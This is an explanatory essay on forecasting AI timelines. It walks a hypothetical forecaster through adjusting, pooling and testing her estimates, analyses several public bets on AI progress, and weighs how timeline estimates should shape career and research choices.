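The two reasons that concern only adoption don't belong in a forecast of what AI could do. Ines judges that they had lowered her odds by a quarter. Removing them raises her odds from 0.25 to 0.33 and her probability from 20% to 25%. She keeps the last reason because a chip shortage would delay the ability itself.

Now she corrects for the record of similar forecasts. Todd found that experts had mostly expected progress to be too slow, and her own old notes show the same error: AI improved about 1.25 times as fast as she had forecast. If she is making that mistake again, what she expects within five years will happen within four. At a constant hazard, her probability for 2030 becomes

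1 − 0.75^1.25 ≈ 30%.

She should skip this correction if she already changed her views after those misses, because she would then be counting them twice.

Her colleagues should check their own record too. Lifland and Kokotajlo found in February that progress was running at about 65% of the pace in the *AI 2027* scenario. If the colleagues' curve is even a fifth too fast, their 50% falls to 43%. But the scenario was faster than a median forecast, so they can't use the 65% directly to correct their own estimate, and they leave it at 50%.

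Finally, Ines pools her estimate with theirs. The five read the same papers, so she assumes a correlation of 0.8 between their errors and counts them as 1.19 people:

(0.30 + 1.19 × 0.50) / 2.19 ≈ 41%.

| Step | Ines's choice | Result | Other reasonable choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assume no slowdown | One would have delayed the milestone 25% of the time | 20% | 17–25%, for chances of 10–40% |
| Remove adoption | It had lowered her odds by a quarter | 25% | 20–33%, if it had lowered them by nothing or by half |
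| Correct for past errors | Progress was 1.25 times as fast as she forecast | 30% | 25–35%, for 1 to 1.5 times |
| Pool | Five colleagues count as 1.19 people | 41% | 31–47% |

The 47% in the last row comes from treating the five colleagues as fully independent. The 31% comes from adding a group outside AI safety, which counts as one more person and gives the milestone a 10% chance. So whom she counts as a peer matters more than the exact correlation.

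If Ines takes the lowest option at every step, her independent impression is 17% and her pooled estimate is 27%. If she takes the highest, they are 54% and 51%, and her timeline is no longer longer than her colleagues'. So she should choose her corrections before she works out the answer. Otherwise she could keep adjusting them until they produce the number she started with.

She reports both the 30% she gets from her own reasons and the 41% she gets after counting her colleagues' views, assuming no deliberate slowdown. Someone polling forecasters should use the 30%. For her own plans, she also has to allow for a slowdown, which lowers the 41% to 0.41 × 0.75 = 31%.

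### Stating what is left

Ines's independent estimate is still 20 points below her colleagues'. Others can test the difference only if she names the crux behind it. The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* does this for its forecast of the Automated Coder. It says that nobody knows which time horizon corresponds to that milestone, or whether any finite one does, and that people strongly disagree about how sharply the trend will bend upwards. Critics then know which assumptions to challenge. In economics, AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026) examines forecasts in which AI adds between 0.1% and 30% to annual growth. It traces the spread to three assumptions, each of which leads to predictions that people can already test.

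Ines thinks her crux is whether AI can learn a job. She and her colleagues define a test of whether, by the end of 2028, an AI system working for one client for six months improves as much as a new hire, as judged by clients who don't know which they have.

| | Chance that AI passes | Automation by 2030 if it passes | Automation by 2030 if it fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ines | 40% | 55% | 13% | 30% |
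| Colleagues | 75% | 62% | 14% | 50% |

This is a crux because their estimates will end up within seven points of each other whatever the test result. If the colleagues had still said 50% after a failure, Ines would have had to look for another explanation for the gap.

They also need observations they can make sooner. The next table gives two for the end of 2027. Both sides agree on how likely each result is if automation is coming by 2030, and how likely it is if automation isn't.

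| Observation by the end of 2027 | Chance if automation comes by 2030 | Chance if not | Ines's 30% becomes | Colleagues' 50% becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The best model succeeds on 80% of Remote Labor Index projects | 80% | 50% | 41% if seen, 15% if not | 62% if seen, 29% if not |
| Models match most of a set of new training methods they have never seen | 60% | 25% | 51% if seen, 19% if not | 71% if seen, 35% if not |

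Both sides should also revise their estimates on fixed dates, so that they don't react only to dramatic news. In April, the AI Futures Project tentatively planned to revise its forecasts every quarter.

### Bets and their limits

A bet gives both sides a financial reason to be precise about their disagreement. Ines and her colleagues could bet $100 at even odds on the job-learning test. She would expect to gain $20 and they would expect to gain $50, and the bet would settle early in 2029, probably before AI had caused major disruption. Neither side would expect to gain much from a bet on the Remote Labor Index, because she gives the 80% score a 59% chance and they give it 65%.

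Choosing what to bet on is hard. In *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines* (2022), Barnett and Besiroglu offered to bet that no more than one of seven milestones would occur, either by 2026 at even odds or by 2030 at 3:1. The milestones included a billion-dollar training run, a robot that could reliably empty a dishwasher, and a score of 80% on every task in MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark. Barnett conceded in March 2023 and Besiroglu that December, both well before the deadlines. Barnett later called the milestones badly chosen. For example, guessing scores 25% on MMLU, so 80% wouldn't have shown great competence at any task.

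The bet's odds also didn't fit the dispute. Barnett and Besiroglu were responding to someone who put the chance of extremely dangerous AI within three to seven years at just over 30%. To take the 2030 bet, that person had to risk three dollars to win one, which makes sense only if they thought they had more than a 75% chance of winning. The milestones were easier to reach than dangerous AI, but a commenter pointed out that someone could believe the original claim and still reasonably refuse the bet.

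Sceptics often prefer to bet on economic statistics. Kling, in *AI and the Economy*, quotes the writer Freddie deBoer, who offered to bet that the economy would stay basically normal until February 2029 and argued that nobody can move the goalposts on GDP as they can on AGI. According to a forum user called zeshen, deBoer wins only if, among other things, US unemployment is no higher than 18%, GDP is between 30% below and 35% above its February 2026 level, and no official occupational category has lost half its jobs. These conditions are measurable, but so wide that someone who expects AGI in 2028 could take deBoer's side on most of them. Zeshen sides with deBoer except on the occupations condition, because some categories are small enough to lose half their jobs easily.

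The largest recent bet is a weak test of timelines for the same reason. *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) records that the economist Benjamin Moll and one other sceptic staked $240,000 against $60,000 from the philosopher William MacAskill and two others. MacAskill's side wins if, by the end of 2033, US real GDP per person is at least 15% above the highest level it had reached by a year earlier. The comparison is with the earlier peak so that a rebound from a recession doesn't count, and another clause counts only human beings as people.

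Assuming constant hazard rates, Ines gives a 41% chance that remote work will be automated by the end of 2032, and her colleagues give 65%. If they all think there is a one-in-four chance that 15% growth would then follow in time, Ines gives MacAskill's side of the bet a 10% chance of winning, and her colleagues give it 16%. The odds imply 20%, so they should all bet with Moll, and their bets would not reveal their disagreement about AI.

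That 20% is hard to interpret, because explosive growth would probably make a dollar less valuable to the winner. If a dollar is worth *v* times as much after such growth as without it, betting on growth at 4:1 is worthwhile only for someone who puts the probability of growth above 1 / (1 + 4*v*). With *v* at one half, the threshold rises from 20% to 33%. Each side also has to trust the other to pay, because nobody put money in escrow.

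Someone who expects a catastrophe can bet on it by taking the money now and repaying more if the catastrophe doesn't happen. In *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 k€ that AI will not kill us*, Vasco Grilo describes giving €10,000 to the campaign group PauseAI in 2024 as his side of such a bet. If Colbourn is alive at the end of 2027, he owes Grilo €20,000, adjusted for inflation, so he is in effect paying real interest of 21% a year. Commenters told Colbourn that a loan would be a better deal whatever he thought about the end of the world. He replied that he couldn't get one from a bank, and that he mainly wanted to show how seriously he took the danger. We therefore can't infer much from the terms about how likely he thought a catastrophe was.

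Another bet, which Caplan describes in *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky*, covers upheaval in either direction. Karnofsky wins $5,000 if world output in some year up to 2044 is at least four times its 2024 level or at most half of it, and otherwise pays $1,000. Someone who expects AGI in 2038 might well take Karnofsky's side. The bet separates people who expect a transformation from people who don't, but Ines and her colleagues disagree about when it will come.

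### Doubting the speed but not the direction

Ines's position resembles what Dan Williams calls "responsible AI scepticism". Williams divides the view he doubts into three predictions: AI will automate most of the work of building better AI within a few years, the resulting feedback loop will quickly produce systems far beyond the most capable people, and those systems will transform the world soon afterwards. He doubts the speed of these changes more than their direction.

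This scepticism rules out several popular arguments. A responsible sceptic doesn't dismiss current models as fancy autocomplete, confidently forecast that deep learning is about to stall, or assume that human abilities depend on something machines could never copy. Williams also admits that he knows of no conclusive argument for his side. He concludes that sceptics must accept that the other side might be right, and that this possibility should weigh heavily in collective decisions.

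Many people hold a similar view. The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed economists, AI company employees, policy researchers, accurate forecasters and the public. The median respondent in every group expected substantial advances in AI by 2030 but forecast GDP growth of only 2.5% a year, compared with about 2% in official and private medium-run forecasts. However, someone who accepts where AI is heading can no longer use some of the arguments against it getting there quickly.

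Williams makes the general argument that crazy things rarely happen and that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence. Someone who doubts that AI will ever transform the world might start with a 1% chance that it does so by 2030. If the evidence of 2026 is five times as likely in a world where transformation is that close as in one where it isn't, the probability rises only to 5%. A responsible sceptic accepts that a transformation is coming. If she thinks it will come within about 50 years but has no idea when, she starts with 8% for the next four years, and the same evidence raises that to 30%. She can still dispute the factor of five, but she can no longer use the strangeness of the claim as a reason for a low estimate.

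Doubt about speed is also better supported on some questions than on others. The history of technology supports a sceptic who thinks that hospitals will take 15 years to reorganise, and an AI proving a theorem is not evidence against her view. Doubt about how soon AI will automate AI research is less well supported. Williams himself grants that the forecasting record on capabilities seems to favour the people he disagrees with. A small difference in how fast ideas get harder to find also determines whether the feedback loop speeds up or fades, so someone who accepts that the loop exists can't be very confident that it will be slow.

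The sceptic's position is stable if she attaches numbers to it and most of her doubt is about adoption and economic effects. Without numbers, the position is too easy to keep holding, because "right direction, wrong speed" will sound reasonable every year until the transformation happens. Ines's colleagues can test her version because she gives a number, 30%.

### Acting on a longer estimate

In his essay for Forethought, Ord argues that people should plan for their whole distribution of timelines. He thinks governments and universities do too little to prepare for an early arrival, while people who work on AI risk may neglect projects that take five years or more, such as founding a research field, building an organisation, finishing a doctorate or rising through a government department. Ord once thought it was too late to write another book, since a book needs about five years to have an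 effect. But he gives transformative AI only a one-in-five chance of arriving in that time, so the book keeps 80% of the value it would otherwise have. He guesses that when someone's best option takes five to ten years to produce results, it is still the best about half the time after allowing for AI.

Ord adds that the world would be different if AGI arrived late. By 2035 other companies may lead, China may make its own advanced chips, and voters may demand laws that no politician would propose now. Anyone planning for that world should rely less on today's officials and executives.

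The main reply is that work counts for more if AI comes early, because few people are working on the problem yet and they know which companies and methods to focus on. In the newsletter Multiplier, tlevin illustrates this with a choice between starting a policy job in January 2027 and first taking a two-year master's degree that would make the person 40% more effective until 2036. Ryan Greenblatt puts 15% of the important decisions about AI before 2029, 25% in 2029–2032, 20% in 2033–2036 and the rest later. Counting decisions up to 2036, starting the job in 2027 scores 15 + 25 + 20 = 60, and taking the degree first scores 1.4 × (25 + 20) = 63.

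In tlevin's calculation, getting the degree scores slightly higher than starting work now if early and later work count equally. If work before 2029 is three times as valuable as work in the following eight years, starting now scores 90 and the degree scores 63. Starting now scores higher whenever the multiplier for early work is above 1.2, so that multiplier is the most important number in the calculation. Tlevin says it comes from crudely reusing an old survey and may be quite wrong.

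Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) objects that the value of a good future matters as well as the chance of saving it. Its two forecasters estimate that a future without an AI takeover is worth 30 to 50% more if AI research is fully automated in 2035 rather than 2027, mainly because a sudden arrival makes it easier for a few people to take power. Someone should therefore favour the early scenario only if they could reduce the risk of an AI takeover by 30 to 50% more in that scenario. Experienced researchers who can start at once may meet that condition, but donors probably don't, because they can't usefully spend tens of billions of dollars in a year. The forecasters call many of their inputs guesses and say they might have ranked the scenarios differently on another day.

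Slow research can also keep some value if AGI arrives before it is finished. *Short Timelines Don’t Devalue Long Horizon Research* argues that AIs could continue a partly developed research programme, and that without one, people would have to rely more on the AIs' own judgement about what to study.

Some people who campaign for a pause in AI development think forecasting timelines is rarely worthwhile. They think a plan that changes with every new model is too fragile, and that people drop good projects that would have the most impact in 2029 and spend months looking for faster ones that turn out worse. Ines can check whether this is true of her own choice.

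She can either write briefings for the current government or build a training programme that pays off only after 2030. The briefings are worth 1 if AI hasn't automated remote work by then and *L* if it has. The programme is worth *V* if AI hasn't and nothing if it has. With a probability *p* of automation by 2030, the programme is better when *V*(1 − *p*) is greater than (1 − *p*) + *Lp*, which means when *p* is below

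(*V* − 1) / (*V* − 1 + *L*).

| Value of the programme (*V*) | Threshold if early work has no extra value (*L* = 1) | Threshold if it is worth three times as much (*L* = 3) |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 9% | 3% |
| 1.5 | 33% | 14% |
| 2 | 50% | 25% |
| 3 | 67% | 40% |
| 5 | 80% | 57% |

Ines uses her 31% for this decision. The same allowance for a slowdown lowers her colleagues' 50% to 38%. She and her colleagues would choose differently in only one of the ten cases, where *V* is 1.5 and *L* is 1. Even there the choice matters little, because the programme is worth 1.04 by her estimate and 0.93 by theirs, against 1 for the briefings. The campaigners are therefore right about this part of the gap.

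Her original 15% would have mattered more if the programme were worth 2 and early work counted three times. She would then have chosen the programme at 15%, but at 31% she should choose the briefings, which are worth 1.62 against the programme's 1.38. The programme would again be the better choice, at 1.69, if AI researchers could use half its value when automation came first. When the options are this close, she would learn more by looking into *V* and *L* than by spending another month on her timeline.

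Ines thinks the programme is worth 3, so she starts it. If both observations for 2027 come in, and she treats them as independent, her pooled estimate will rise from 41% to 73%, or 55% after allowing for a slowdown. That would be above the 40% threshold for *L* = 3, so she should consider moving to briefings in January 2028. By then she will have done part of the programme, which is a reason to finish it if little is left.
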